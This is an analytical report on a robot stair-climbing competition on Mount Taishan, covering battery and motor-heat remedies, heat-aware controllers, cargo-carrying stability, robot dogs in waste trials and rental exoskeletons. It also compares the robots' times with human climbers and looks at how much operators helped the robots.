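The usual remedy was a fresh battery. The A2 has an advantage because its two batteries are hot-swappable, as The Robot Report notes. A team can replace one while the other powers the robot, which avoids a restart.

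### What each remedy costs in time

煦烽科技C位 argues that future competitions should publish every team's battery changes and repair times. Without such records, the costs on Mount Taishan are a matter of estimation:

| Remedy | What it fixes | Rough time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-swapping a battery | Low charge | 30 seconds to 1 minute |
| Changing a battery and restarting | Low charge | 1 to 3 minutes |
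| Spraying water on the motors | Heat | A few seconds, or more if the robot stops |
| Resting | Heat | 6 minutes or more |
| Replacing a foot part | Wear or breakage | 1 to 5 minutes |

The A2 covers about 94 m of path per minute, so carrying a second battery can be faster than stopping for one. If a battery weighs 2.5 kg, leaving it behind would make the A2 about 7% lighter and reduce motor heat by about 13%. A team should carry both batteries if the robot's motors are cool and one battery might not last, but might do better with a single battery if the motors are hot and there is charge to spare.

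Some teams cooled their robots with water spray, 煦烽科技C位 reports. Water absorbs about 2,400 J per gram as it evaporates. Ségas and colleagues put the heat capacity of a Go2 motor at 421 J per degree, so evaporating one gram could cool the motor by nearly 6 °C if all the heat came from it. Much of the water runs off, and the windings stay hotter than the casing for a while, but a few grams could still shorten a rest by several minutes.

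A robot with built-in liquid cooling doesn't need a person to cool it with a spray bottle. Ségas and colleagues note that the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors. But a liquid cooling system adds cost, uses power and adds weight that a robot climbing a mountain has to lift up every step.

### Controllers that keep the motors cooler

Researchers have also reduced motor heat by training robots to walk differently. Three studies from 2026 compared an ordinary controller with a heat-aware one on real quadrupeds:

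| Study | Robot and load | Ground | Ordinary controller | Heat-aware controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | A1, 3 kg | Flat | Overheated after 7 minutes | Over 26 minutes, until the battery was empty |
| Wan and colleagues | A1, 3 kg | 650 m outdoors, with stairs | Overheated after about 5 minutes | Finished in about 13 minutes |
| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, 5 kg | Flat | Overheated after 19 minutes | 174 minutes, until the battery was empty |
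| Ségas and colleagues | Go2, no load | Circuit with stairs and a ramp | Overheated after 111 minutes | 193 minutes, until the battery was empty |

Qian and colleagues gave the network the temperature of each motor and penalised it if a motor near its limit kept getting hotter. The robot learned to hold its body higher, which reduced the torque at its knees.

However, they trained the robot on nearly flat ground. When Wan and colleagues tested a similar controller on simulated stairs, the robot consistently fell or got stuck. Training it on difficult terrain did not help, because the robot ended up standing still, which kept it cool.

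Wan and colleagues kept an ordinary walking network and added a second one that corrected its movements more strongly as the motors warmed up. In simulated runs that started with the motors at 58 °C, this reduced overheating from about 70% of runs to less than 10%. But the robot drifted off course in about 70% of its runs on stairs, because turning away from the climb reduced the heat. On a narrow path beside a rock wall, drifting could be as bad as stopping.

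Ségas and colleagues left temperature out of the network's inputs altogether. During training, their program calculated the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. This prediction changes within a single stride, so the network can learn from it in a run of a few seconds. The penalty is

*r* = ((*x*₁²⁰ + *x*₂²⁰ + … + *x*₁₂²⁰)/12)^(1/20)

where each *x* is 0 for a predicted motor temperature of 40 °C or less and 1 for 80 °C. The high power makes the hottest motor count most. If eleven motors are heading for 50 °C and one for 76 °C, the penalty is about 0.8. If all twelve are heading for 56 °C, it is only 0.4, even though the average temperature is higher. The network therefore learns to spread the work between the joints.

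The stair circuit is the closest of these tests to Mount Taishan. Its steps were 25.2 cm deep and about 19.5 cm high, almost the same height as the mountain's average. With the heat-aware controller, the Go2 used 8.8 Wh per 239 m lap, compared with 13.4 Wh with the ordinary one, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C. But it climbed the stairs at only 0.7 m/s, and its motors could recover on the flat and downhill parts of every lap, which they could do much less on the climb from Hongmen.

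The Go2 also walked with a higher body, whereas Beijing Lingyi chose a crouch on the mountain. The best posture may be low on the steepest flights, where a fall is the main danger, and high on the paving between them, where the motors can cool.

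## Carrying goods and helping walkers, in the race and in daily use

Porters have carried supplies up Mount Taishan for centuries, and the cargo race copied their job. Robot dogs already do some of this work on the mountain, so the cargo race was closer to an existing use than the speed events were. On race day, 凤凰网 photographed a descending porter meeting a loaded robot dog on its way up.

### Eggs, watermelons and thermos flasks

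The robots carried bottled water, instant noodles, eggs, watermelons and thermos flasks up 3.3 km of path with more than 2,100 steps. Chen Xiyun of Unitree told 张, 滕 and 邵 that the aim was to bring the race closer to everyday life. Water is heavy, flasks are tall and awkward to tie down, melons can roll, and eggs break. Teams lost points for damage to delicate goods, according to Xinhua, so climbing as fast as possible wasn't always the best strategy.

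How hard a landing jolts an egg depends on how far the egg falls and how much room it has to stop. If the robot's body drops 2 cm at each landing and stops within 0.5 cm, the eggs slow down at about four times gravity. Foam that compresses by another 2 cm reduces this to 0.8 times gravity. But soft padding also lets a heavy load sway, so it suits eggs better than water.

The loads varied widely. Jimu News saw several robots carrying melons and eggs that weighed 13 kg. 杨 reported that the Unitree B2 that came second carried 66 kg of goods, or 74 kg with the frame, between Wanxianlou and Doumu Palace. That is about the weight of the heaviest quadrupeds in the competition.

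The B2's 66 kg load fits the rule that each robot had to carry its own weight, but the 13 kg loads don't, unless the robots carrying them were very small. Loads probably changed along the way, since the robots had to load and unload at several task points. If so, 66 kg is the B2's load for one fairly easy stretch, from Wanxianlou to Doumu Palace, which by subtraction is about 0.9 km with 300 steps. The remaining 1,500 steps to the finish are much closer together, and it is unclear how much the B2 carried up them.

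Lingsi's D50 won in 1 hour 51 minutes 29 seconds, an average of about 0.5 m/s. That is a third of the A2's pace in the speed race, but the time probably includes stops to load and unload. If the D50 made five stops of five minutes each, its walking pace was about 0.64 m/s.

Lingsi also came third with the D50WS, which has wheels at the ends of its legs. 中山网, whose article relies largely on the company, calls it the only robot of this type to win a medal in the quadruped events. A robot like this can roll along paving and lock its wheels to use them as feet on stairs. The cargo course ended before the final 600 m, where the steps are densest, so it probably suited the D50WS better than the speed course did.

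### First across the line, but not the winner

GENISOM AI's cargo robot crossed the line first but did not place in the top three. Lingsi took first and third place, and the B2 came second.

The two-minute gaps between starts are enough to explain this. If the three medallists started third, fourth and fifth, they could have arrived almost two, four and six minutes after GENISOM AI's robot and still had shorter times. These differences are small, since the winner took nearly two hours.

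Deductions for broken eggs are also possible, as is a discount for autonomy, although 煦烽科技C位 mentions the discount only for the speed race. Without the full table of times and deductions, the staggered start is the best guess because it needs the fewest assumptions.

### How a high load tips a robot backwards

The balance formula for an unloaded quadruped also shows how steep a slope a loaded one can stand on. If its body is parallel to the slope, the robot stays upright while

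tan *θ* < *d*/*h*

Here *θ* is the angle of the slope, *d* is the distance along the slope from the centre of mass to the rear feet, and *h* is the height of the centre of mass, measured at right angles to the slope.

A robot with *d* = 0.30 m and its centre of mass at 0.45 m can stand on slopes of up to about 34°. If its centre of mass is at 0.60 m, the limit falls to about 27°. Steps 18 cm high and 30 cm deep rise at 31°, so the robot could stand on them with the lower centre of mass but would fall backwards with the higher one.

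A load raises the centre of mass according to its weight and height:

*h* = (*m*₁*h*₁ + *m*₂*h*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₁ and *h*₁ are the mass and height of the robot and *m*₂ and *h*₂ those of the load. If the load weighs as much as the robot, the combined centre of mass is halfway between the two. Goods centred at 0.75 m on a robot centred at 0.45 m therefore give exactly 0.60 m.

Chen, who led the Beijing Lingyi team, told CCTV News that its robot had to carry four boxes of water, four boxes of noodles and four thermos flasks. Putting the flasks on top would have raised the centre of mass enough to tip the robot over backwards, so the team ordered a custom frame with cloth bags that held them low at the sides.

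This may well have been the B2's 66 kg load. Four boxes of 24 half-litre bottles weigh about 50 kg, which leaves a plausible 16 kg for the noodles and flasks. 杨 credits the B2's second place to the Shanghai Gaoyi team, but Chen counted it among his own four robots' results. Both teams ran official Unitree entries, so they probably worked together.

An example with invented weights shows how much the bags help. The robot weighs 60 kg and has its centre of mass at 0.45 m. It carries 50 kg of boxes centred at 0.70 m and 10 kg of flasks, which can go on top of the boxes at 1.0 m or in side bags at 0.45 m. Crouching lowers everything by 10 cm.

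| Arrangement | Height of combined centre of mass | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 0.45 m | 34° |
| Flasks on top | 0.60 m | 27° |
| Flasks in side bags | 0.55 m | 28° |
| Flasks on top, crouching | 0.50 m | 31° |
| Flasks in side bags, crouching | 0.45 m | 33° |

The bags alone aren't enough for the 31° steps, and crouching alone leaves the robot right at its limit. Together they give it about two degrees to spare. Beijing Lingyi did both, although crouching makes the knee motors hotter.

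Two degrees is still very little for a moving robot. When a robot speeds up, its load resists and pulls it backwards, so the condition becomes

tan *θ* + *a*/(*g* cos *θ*) < *d*/*h*

where *a* is the acceleration up the slope. In the last row of the table, an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² uses up the whole margin. The robot would reach that by going from a standstill to half a metre a second in one second. It can get more room by leaning forward or moving the load towards its front feet.

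A load that slides backwards makes matters worse. Zhou Tong of Yobotics listed shifting cargo among the things a robot on the mountain must handle at every step. Side bags help with this too, since a flask in a fitted pocket can't slide far, but they make the robot wider on a path where some robots hit the wall.

### Robot dogs at work since 2024

The property company that handles the mountain's waste tested robot dogs for carrying rubbish from 19 to 21 October 2024. *Robotic dogs take out trash on Mount Tai* (Zhao, 2024) describes prototypes with a shelf and a box for 30 to 40 kg. Staff controlled the robots during the climb. The company tested their climbing, endurance and emergency manoeuvres at the base, in the middle and near the top of the mountain.

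The robots could reach the summit in under two hours, compared with about four for an adult tourist without luggage. It is unclear whether they were fully loaded. The company also said the robots had adapted to more than 80% of the mountain's terrain, but a delivery robot needs to manage its whole route. If any of the remaining terrain lies between the rubbish and the collection point, someone has to carry the load across it or help the robot.

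The difficult part included the Eighteen Bends, a stairway near the summit with slopes of more than 45°. At 45°, *d* has to be larger than *h*, so the robot in the earlier example would need its centre of mass below 30 cm if it kept its body parallel to the stairs. Jin Da, a market manager at Unitree, gave the danger to crowds as another reason for further work there. A 60 kg robot carrying 40 kg of rubbish could seriously injure anyone below it if it fell.

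Jin also wanted a better seal for the rubbish and a higher storage box. A higher box might keep the load clear of the legs and steps, but it also raises the centre of mass, which Beijing Lingyi lowered for the race.

By August 2026 a robot dog was carrying bottled water up the mountain and rubbish down, according to China Daily's *China's scenic peaks welcome a new robotic workforce* (2026). It carried 30 to 45 kg a trip, about as much as a porter, and ran for four to six hours on a charge. Wang Yunpeng, who helps manage the area around the South Gate to Heaven near the summit, told 张, 滕 and 邵 in November that robots had taken over some of the most repetitive and strenuous carrying.

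The published loads are easy to confuse because they describe different tasks:

| Robot | Load | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyvet | 20 kg | While moving, according to its maker |
| Prototypes in 2024 | 30 to 40 kg | Waste trials |
| Working robot in 2026 | 30 to 45 kg | Each trip |
| Working robot in 2026 | up to 120 kg | Standing still |
| B2 in the cargo race | 66 kg | About 0.9 km with 300 steps |

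The working robot carries much less than it can hold while standing. When it trots, each supporting leg bears twice the load it would with all four feet down, and the knees must also bend and push. The lighter load also leaves a margin for heat and wear, which matters more for a robot that has to work again the next day.

According to its maker, Cyvet can carry more than its own weight of 15 kg, but it would still need two or three trips to move a porter's load. A larger robot is probably more practical for this job, even though Cyvet is easier to lift out of the way.

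### How many robots, and at what cost

It is unclear how many robot dogs work on the mountain. China Daily describes a single robot, while Wang spoke of robots in general.

The mountain produces about 24,000 tonnes of waste a year. Carrying all of it at 45 kg a trip would take about 530,000 robot trips, or roughly 1,460 a day. That would require 365 robots, each making four trips a day. Not all of the waste has to go down the steps, though. The mountain had 8.62 million visitors in 2023, so the waste comes to about 2.8 kg per visitor, far more than people drop on a path. Much of it presumably comes from hotels and restaurants, some of which a vehicle may be able to reach. Even so, a handful of robots can carry only a small part of the waste.

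There is also no good figure for the cost of a robot's trip compared with a porter's. A useful estimate would have to include

cost per trip = purchase price / lifetime trips + attendant's wages + power, batteries and repairs

The cost of each trip depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. A hypothetical 200,000-yuan robot adds 200 yuan to the cost of each trip if it lasts 1,000 trips, but 40 yuan if it lasts 5,000. Worn feet and broken screws during the competition therefore matter for delivery prices as well as for the race.

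The attendant's wages may matter even more. If each robot needs a person to walk with it and carries only as much as a porter, a porter could do the job alone. The robot spares that person the strain, but it saves no labour until one attendant can look after several robots. Li Jinxiang of GENISOM AI said that robots would have to work without close human control to be of much use in transport, inspection and disaster relief.

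Wang Xiao, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, told 煦烽科技C位 that climbing skills could transfer to inspections of power facilities, tunnels and chemical plants, but that long-term operation and economics still needed testing. He would use robots first in dangerous places, then for heavy, repetitive work. This order makes sense because a robot that costs more than a worker may still be worth using where the worker could get hurt.

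### How a hip exoskeleton times its push

Exoskeletons can also make the climb easier by helping the person's own legs. The ones that tourists rent on Mount Taishan fit around the waist and thighs. On a stair, such a device can pull the thigh up as the foot swings forward, then press it down and back as the leg straightens and lifts the body.

It has to know where the wearer is in the stride. Sensors at the hips can measure the angle of each thigh and how fast it is moving. In a simple model, the thigh swings back and forth like a pendulum:

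*θ* = *A* sin *φ*

Here *θ* is the thigh's angle from the middle of its swing, *A* is the size of the swing and *φ* is the phase, which goes from 0° to 360° in each stride. The device can find the phase from

tan *φ* = *ωθ* / *θ̇*

where *θ̇* is the speed of the thigh and *ω* is 2π divided by the length of a stride in seconds. Suppose a stride takes 1.2 seconds, and the thigh is 15° forward of the middle and still moving forward at 60° a second. The phase is then about 53°. The thigh will reach its foremost point at 90°, about an eighth of a second later, so the device can prepare to change from lifting to pressing down.

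A push that comes late is partly wasted. If the push also rises and falls smoothly, the share of its work that still helps the leg is the cosine of the delay, with the whole stride counted as 360°:

| Delay | Stride of 1.2 s | Stride of 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 s | 87% | 77% |
| 0.2 s | 50% | 17% |
| 0.3 s | 0% | −50% |

A negative number means that the device works against the leg. This matches what Sun Kuan, the founder of the exoskeleton company Hypershell, noticed when he wore a prototype for three hours in a park in 2023. People's Daily's *体验外骨骼，重新认识科创“超能力”* (2026) reports that the prototype pushed out of time with his hips, and that the timing got worse as he walked faster. He dropped that version and started again.

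Current devices are designed to predict the movement. *爬过泰山，走进客厅* (沈, 2026) describes software that predicts it about 0.2 seconds ahead and adjusts the assistance 2,500 times a second. In the table, removing a 0.2-second delay doubles the useful work at the slower pace and multiplies it by almost six at the faster one.

The People's Daily reporter felt Hypershell's newer device adjust over the first three steps and match the stride by the fourth. The company also advertises a response within 0.31 seconds. This probably refers to how quickly the device adapts to a change in gait, because a delay that long in every push would make it useless.

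Some people walk too unevenly for the simple model. Dai Hui, a regional manager at the robotics company MileBot, told Xinhua that the company's exoskeleton recognises the shorter steps of some older people and can assist only one leg, which may help people with partial paralysis after a stroke. It can also add resistance for training. Stairs also require changes in the timing and size of the push. NUS's *Hip Exoskeleton* presents a university device designed for climbing and descending stairs, uphill cycling and uneven ground.

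### The exoskeleton event

On race day, 凤凰网 photographed exoskeleton wearers arriving at Zhongtianmen, the end of the full course. That afternoon, 快科技 reported that the results would follow, but it remains unclear who won or how the judges measured the effort saved.

The method matters because an ordinary race would mostly measure the wearers' fitness. Suppose one person climbs the course in 70 minutes without an exoskeleton and 66 with one, while another takes 100 minutes without and 85 with. The first person wins by 19 minutes, but the second person's exoskeleton cut their time by 15%, compared with only 6% for the first person's.

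In a fair test, each person would climb with and without the device, on different days and in random order. The test should also measure effort directly, since a wearer may use the help to climb more comfortably instead of faster. Researchers usually do this with a breathing mask that records the oxygen a person uses and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Some people should also wear the device switched off, to separate the effect of its push from the burden of carrying it.

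### From ten exoskeletons to 500

The rental scheme began with ten exoskeletons over the 2025 Spring Festival. According to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ-made walking assist robot becomes a viral hit* (2025), they were the π, which the Shenzhen company Kenqing Technology developed with the mountain's tourism group. Visitors paid 60 to 80 yuan, depending on time and distance. More than 200 people used the ten devices, according to University of Marburg's *Robotic exoskeletons help Chinese tourists climb the country’s most punishing mountain* (2025), a repost of a news report.

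More than 400,000 people visited during the holiday, so only about one in 2,000 tried an exoskeleton. There were ten devices, so supply was probably the limit. China Daily's *Robots help climbers conquer Taishan* reported that the tourism group planned to put 200 on sale by March and raise production to 3,000 by June, at an estimated cost of less than 10,000 yuan each. By December 2025, the group had sent 500 to key places on the mountain.

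At 70 yuan per rental, a 10,000-yuan device pays for itself after 143 rentals, or about five months at one rental a day. The actual number of rentals needed would be higher because the group also has to pay for staff, cleaning, batteries and repairs. This business is still much easier to assess than the robot dogs because customers carry the machine up the mountain themselves.

China Daily's *Exoskeletons take visitors to top of Taishan Mountain* (2025) credits the devices with a significant increase in visitors, including 28% more elderly tourists by October 2025. The exoskeletons can't plausibly explain an increase that large. If one in ten visitors in 2023 was elderly, a 28% rise would mean about 240,000 more elderly visitors. Even 500 exoskeletons, each rented twice a day for 300 days, would have served only 300,000 customers of all ages, and there were far fewer than 500 at the start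 of the year. Most of the elderly renters would probably have visited anyway.

沈 reports that more than 50 scenic areas in China now rent out exoskeletons, for 80 to 200 yuan a time. A rental company only needs each visitor to want one once. Selling to households is harder because buyers have to keep using the device. 沈 notes that the industry lacks both long-term data on this and a common test standard.

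### Can a 1.8 kg device save 30% to 50% of the effort?

China Daily reported in 2025 that the exoskeletons on Mount Taishan provide 30% to 50% assistance, and in 2026 that they reduce a climber's effort by more than 30%. People's Daily gives a 63% reduction in muscle fatigue for Hypershell's device. None of these articles explains how the figures were measured, and the figures may not describe the same thing. A device that supplies 30% of the force at the hip can save much less than 30% of the climber's energy, because climbing stairs also uses the knees, ankles and trunk.

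A rough check is to compare the battery's capacity with the energy needed for the climb. Lifting a 70 kg person 600 m takes 114 Wh, or an average of 76 W over an hour and a half. An exoskeleton that does 30% to 50% of that work has to deliver 34 to 57 Wh.

MileBot's exoskeleton also weighs 1.8 kg, plus about 0.2 kg for the battery. A good lithium battery of that weight holds roughly 50 Wh. If 70% of that energy reaches the legs, the wearer gets 35 Wh, or about 31% of the energy needed for the lift. The lower end of the claim is therefore possible for a single climb to Zhongtianmen, but the upper end would need a bigger battery.

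However, China Daily also says the Kenqing device runs for more than five hours on a charge. If its battery also holds about 35 Wh, it would average only 7 W over five hours, or 9% of the power needed for the climb. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the battery is much larger or the five hours include a lot of level ground, descent or gentler assistance. A tourist who chooses the strongest setting will probably have to change the battery on the way, and the tourism group planned service points for this.

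Wearing a 2 kg device adds about 3% to the work of lifting a 70 kg person, so even 9% assistance would leave a small benefit.

### The 28 signed projects

Tai'an held a trade fair and investment talks alongside the competition. CCTV News reported 110 exhibitors, about 20,000 visitors and 28 signed projects. The projects covered manufacturing, data, education and training, practical applications, computing platforms and research. Besides climbing robots, the exhibits included a firefighting water cannon and a medical robot.

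The city's total of 3.95 billion yuan for 28 projects averages about 141 million yuan per project. Deals of that size are more likely to involve factories or computing centres than robots for the mountain. CCTV News describes the projects in a heading as 落地, which usually means that a project has gone ahead, but its text reports only that the parties signed them.

It is unclear whether any of the deals has put a robot to work. 煦烽科技C位 recommends tracking how many lead to deployment, customer acceptance and repeat orders, and publishing the progress at the next event. Repeat orders would be the best evidence, because a customer who has used a robot for a year knows what it costs to run, but it is too early to expect them a month after the fair. The robot dogs took up to 22 months to go from waste trials in October 2024 to the regular work China Daily described in August 2026.

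## Judging the results: times, human help and the claim of a world first

The reports on the two speed races contain four official times, set by three robots on three courses. 滕 and 张 give the winners' times, and Zhang adds the time of the humanoid runner-up, the Yobotics E1.

| Robot | Course | Length | Steps | Time | Average speed | Steps per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, quadruped | Full course | 3.9 km | 3,100 | 43:41 | 1.5 m/s | 71 |
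| NE01, humanoid | Official humanoid segment | 1.6 km | 600 | 27:26 | 1.0 m/s | 22 |
| E1, humanoid | Official humanoid segment | 1.6 km | 600 | 36:18 | 0.7 m/s | 17 |
| NE01, humanoid | Humanoid challenge segment | 1.7 km | 1,500 | 55:34 | 0.5 m/s | 27 |

The organisers gave the step counts as minimums, so the true rates are slightly higher. Unitree's subsidiary also took second place in the quadruped race, its team leader Chen Xiyun told CCTV News, but he did not give that robot's time.

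The E1's time of 36 minutes 18 seconds must be for the official segment of 1.6 km. Zhang writes only that it completed "the course", which could be taken to mean the 3.9 km main course described in the same article. Over that distance, the E1 would have beaten the A2 by more than seven minutes, but it came second in the humanoid race.

### Why the times don't make one ranking

Whether the NE01 was faster on the official segment or the challenge segment depends on whether speed is measured by distance or by height. On the challenge segment it covered distance about half as fast as on the official one, but it climbed more steps per minute. If each step is 19 cm high, it gained about 4.2 m of height a minute on the official segment and 5.1 m on the challenge segment.

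Converting a time from one course to another doesn't work well either. The A2 would take about 18 minutes to cover the 1.6 km to Doumu Palace at its average speed, but only eight and a half minutes to climb the 600 steps on the way at its average step rate. The real figure could be anywhere in between. Only a split time would show it, and the referees posted along the path could have recorded one.

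It is fairer to compare the NE01's combined time, which was 83 minutes from Hongmen to Hutian Pavilion. The A2 went 600 m further, up another 1,000 steps, in little more than half that time. The NE01 was 28 minutes quicker than the winning cargo quadruped over the same 3.3 km, but the quadruped was carrying a load and had to stop at task points.

The sum assumes that 55 minutes 34 seconds covers the challenge segment alone, as 煦烽科技C位 reports. 滕 and 张's wording could also mean that it is the total time from Hongmen. That is hard to believe, because the NE01 would then have climbed the 1,500 steps in about 28 minutes, at the same speed as on the much gentler stretch below.

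### No humanoid on all 3,100 steps

There is no sign that any humanoid climbed the full course. The NE01 climbed about 2,100 steps, or two thirds of the total, because the challenge segment ended at Hutian Pavilion.

The NE01 would have needed another 20 minutes to reach Zhongtianmen at its speed on the challenge segment, or 37 minutes at its step rate on that segment. The second estimate is probably closer, because most of the last 600 m is stairs. The whole climb would then have taken about two hours, if nothing overheated or broke.

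It is also unclear how many robots finished each race. Humanoids could have done much worse than the city's overall finishing rate of 86.5%. For example, if 20 of the 89 teams brought humanoids and all 12 teams that failed to finish were among them, only 40% of the humanoids would have finished.

Xinhua reported that several humanoids lost their balance and that some fell shortly after setting off. The stretch of path above Hongmen has the fewest steps for its length, so those robots fell on what should have been the easiest part.

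### Faster than a tourist, slower than a racer

Li Jinxiang of GENISOM AI told 张, 滕 and 邵 that robots are now faster than people in pure climbing speed. The reporters agreed that robots could easily beat humans on this measure. Whether this is true depends on which people the robots are compared with.

Most walkers need 1.5 to 2 hours from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen, and 快科技 adds that less fit tourists often need more than two. The A2 was at least twice as fast. People who climb this path for a living, including companions hired by tourists, take about 40 to 45 minutes, according to 程, who appears to have the figure from UNIUBI AI. The winning robot was therefore about as fast as a professional companion.

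Human runners are faster still. Mount Taishan has held an annual climbing race since 1987. China Daily's *Intl Mount Tai Climbing Festival opens* gives distances, heights and winning times for the 34th, in 2020. The women finished at Zhongtianmen, as the quadrupeds did, but started lower down, at Dai Temple. The men continued to the South Gate to Heaven, near the summit.

| Climber | Distance | Height gained | Time | Average speed | Height per minute |
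|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hikers | 3.9 km | about 600 m | 90 to 120 min | 0.5 to 0.7 m/s | 5 to 7 m |
| Professional companions | 3.9 km | about 600 m | 40 to 45 min | 1.4 to 1.6 m/s | 13 to 15 m |
| A2 | 3.9 km | about 600 m | 43:41 | 1.5 m/s | 14 m |
| Zhou Xian, women's winner | 5.4 km | 675 m | 38:23 | 2.3 m/s | 18 m |
| Sang Kehao, men's winner | 8.1 km | 1,255 m | 62:18 | 2.2 m/s | 20 m |

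Zhou Xian ran 1.5 km farther and climbed 75 m more than the A2, but finished more than five minutes faster. If she ran the extra 1.5 km at 4 m/s, she had about 32 minutes left for the robots' course. At his average pace, Sang Kehao would have climbed that course in about 30 minutes, and he held that pace for twice the height.

More recent results are similar. 梁 (2026), in *2026第40届泰山国际登山比赛鸣枪开赛*, reports that Peter Kiprop Kosgei of Kenya won the September 2026 men's race in 1 hour 3 minutes 39 seconds, and Tang Hongfang won the women's race in 1 hour 18 minutes 5 seconds. Both ran 8.6 km to the summit. Tang, the slower of the two, averaged 1.8 m/s, compared with 1.5 m/s for the A2 on half the mountain.

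China Daily's step count for the 2020 race casts slight doubt on the count for the robots' course. The newspaper gives 2,399 steps to Zhongtianmen from a start below Hongmen, while the organisers of the robot race give more than 3,100 from Hongmen. The runners may have bypassed some flights, or the two counts may differ in whether they include low kerbs and landings. With the lower count, the A2 climbed at most 55 steps a minute instead of 71, but the comparison of times and heights would stay the same.

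The comparison with people is less flattering for humanoids. An ordinary hiker who takes 90 to 120 minutes to reach Zhongtianmen would pass Hutian Pavilion after roughly 60 to 100 minutes. The best humanoid in the race, the NE01, took 83 minutes, which is within the range for an ordinary hiker.

### Operators who couldn't keep up

Jimu News reported that the operators could only just keep up with the quadrupeds by jogging, so the race also tested the operators' fitness. An operator who followed the A2 to the finish had to climb as fast as a professional companion while watching the robot and holding a remote control.

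Wang Jian, an engineer with one of the teams from Shenzhen, told CCTV News that his colleagues took turns climbing because doing it all the time would tire anyone out. 闪电新闻 reported that a navigation engineer and other team members finished one quadruped's run as a relay. Xinhua's *Robot dog waits for human teammate at climbing contest* (2026) shows a robot that got ahead of its controller and had to stop. Ten such waits of 15 seconds would add two and a half minutes, so a robot's slow time could be due to its controller.

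It is unclear why that robot stopped. It may have been close to the limit of its radio range, or the team may have programmed it to stay near a person for safety. A robot could also choose its own route while an operator runs behind it with an emergency stop, so the running operator does not prove that someone was steering.

A few robots needed more control. One quadruped in the speed race failed to stop and ran into a shop beside the path, according to 闪电新闻. 凤凰网 photographed another that had knocked over equipment at the edge of the course. These accidents were harmless, but people are likely to stand in a shop doorway, where a robot could hit them.

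### Ropes, lifting and repairs

Operators and crews helped the robots in several other ways, and some kinds of help affected the climb much more than others:

| Help | What the robot still did | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Balanced and placed its feet | A person chose the route and speed |
| Slack safety rope | Everything, unless it fell | Little, apart from limiting damage |
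| Pulling on a rope | Part of the climbing and balancing | Made the climb easier |
| Lifting or carrying | Nothing while off the ground | Replaced part of the climb, with a time penalty |
| Repairs, cooling and fresh batteries | All the climbing between stops | Let it continue after a failure |

凤凰网 reported both safety ropes on humanoids and ropes used to pull robots up some steep stretches. The two can look the same in a photograph, but only the pulling ropes help a robot climb.

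Gravity pulls a 35 kg humanoid down a 31° staircase with a force of about 177 N. Someone who pulls on the rope with 50 N, the force needed to hold up a 5 kg bag, provides 28% of the force needed to overcome this. The pull helps even more with balance. If the rope is attached 1 m above the feet, the same 50 N cancels the tipping effect of a centre of mass about 12 cm too far back, on treads that may be only 18 cm deep. A robot that would fall backwards by itself could climb quite steadily with this help.

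凤凰网 did not name the robots that people pulled, so it is unclear whether the pulling affected any of the leading results. The rules added time when staff helped a robot by hand, but it is also unclear whether pulling on a rope counted as such help.

A fall doesn't always lead to an intervention. 闪电新闻 described a robot that slipped and fell during the final, then slowly corrected its posture by itself. This recovery is a better sign for practical use than a run without a fall on a taut rope, because a robot alone on a mountain will eventually slip.

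煦烽科技C位 argues that the organisers should record steering, pulling and carrying separately, since a safety rope may be only a precaution. This seems right, because a single total of "interventions" would count holding a slack rope the same as carrying a robot up a flight of stairs.

### The network and the power supply

The competition also needed network and power equipment that a hiker doesn't. 煦烽科技C位 reports that a team from the telecoms company China Unicom laid nearly 10 km of optical fibre along the route and set up 11 wireless connection points and four base stations. That is about one connection point for every 350 m of path. A 500 kW generator truck stood by, and the organisers assigned staff to protect the power supply 127 times during the event.

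The robots can have used very little of this power. A full pair of A2 batteries holds about 0.9 kWh, so the truck could in principle recharge about 550 pairs an hour. The truck was probably there mainly for the live broadcast and as a backup for the network.

It is unclear whether any team relied on the fibre network. A robot that computes everything on board needs no connection, and an operator a few metres behind it can use a direct radio link. But a team would have needed the network to watch its robot's camera from the foot of the mountain or to run part of its software on a remote computer. This matters for rescue work, because an earthquake or landslide that makes a robot useful may also have cut the network.

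煦烽科技C位 points out that the equipment mainly served the race and the broadcast, so its cost should not count as the cost of running a robot. A company using robots for mountain inspection would still have to budget for some form of communication, charging and repair.

### Cyvet's 35 minutes 47 seconds

The fastest reported robot climb of the full course took place in testing, not in the race. UNIUBI AI told both Zhang and 程 that Cyvet had climbed autonomously from Hongmen to Zhongtianmen in 35 minutes 47 seconds. That is nearly eight minutes faster than the A2's winning time, and works out to an average of 1.8 m/s and 87 steps a minute.

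钛媒体 reports that a run during the competition was completed without remote control, a preset trajectory or a battery change. The same was probably true of the test run, which the company calls autonomous.

Cyvet finished third at best, because Unitree's subsidiary took the first two places. It would have won easily if it had repeated its test time on 2 November without large penalties, especially as the scoring favoured autonomous robots. 程's article, published the day after the race, gives Cyvet's test time and its first place in autonomous qualifying, but no time for the final.

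Part of the gap may come from comparing a best time with a single attempt. If Cyvet's runs averaged 42 minutes and typically varied by 4 minutes either way, the best of ten would probably take about 36 minutes. The team had enough time for ten runs during its two weeks on the mountain.

The test run may also have had an emptier path, drier stone or a different way of timing stops. It was probably not the qualifying run, since the fastest quadruped reported that day took about an hour. The time of 35 minutes 47 seconds is best read as its maker's claim about what Cyvet can do on a good day. If an independent timekeeper confirmed it, the time would be more impressive than the A2's, because Cyvet weighs less than half as much and had nobody steering it.

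### First competition or first climb?

滕 and 张 called the event the world's first competition for "embodied intelligence" robots in a real mountain setting. Embodied intelligence means AI that controls a physical body. CCTV News, the organiser's own news service, had more reason than anyone to make the larger claim, but it called the event only the first robot competition in China based on natural mountain terrain. Thompson's English headline said robots completed the 3,100-step climb "in a world first", which sounds like a claim about the climb itself.

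The claim of a world first is wrong if it means the first climb by a robot. Robot dogs could already reach Mount Taishan's summit in the waste trials of October 2024, according to the company that ran them, and Miki and colleagues' quadruped had climbed the Etzel at least four years before the race. GENISOM AI's robot had also reached Zhongtianmen on the same course in the qualifying round a week earlier.

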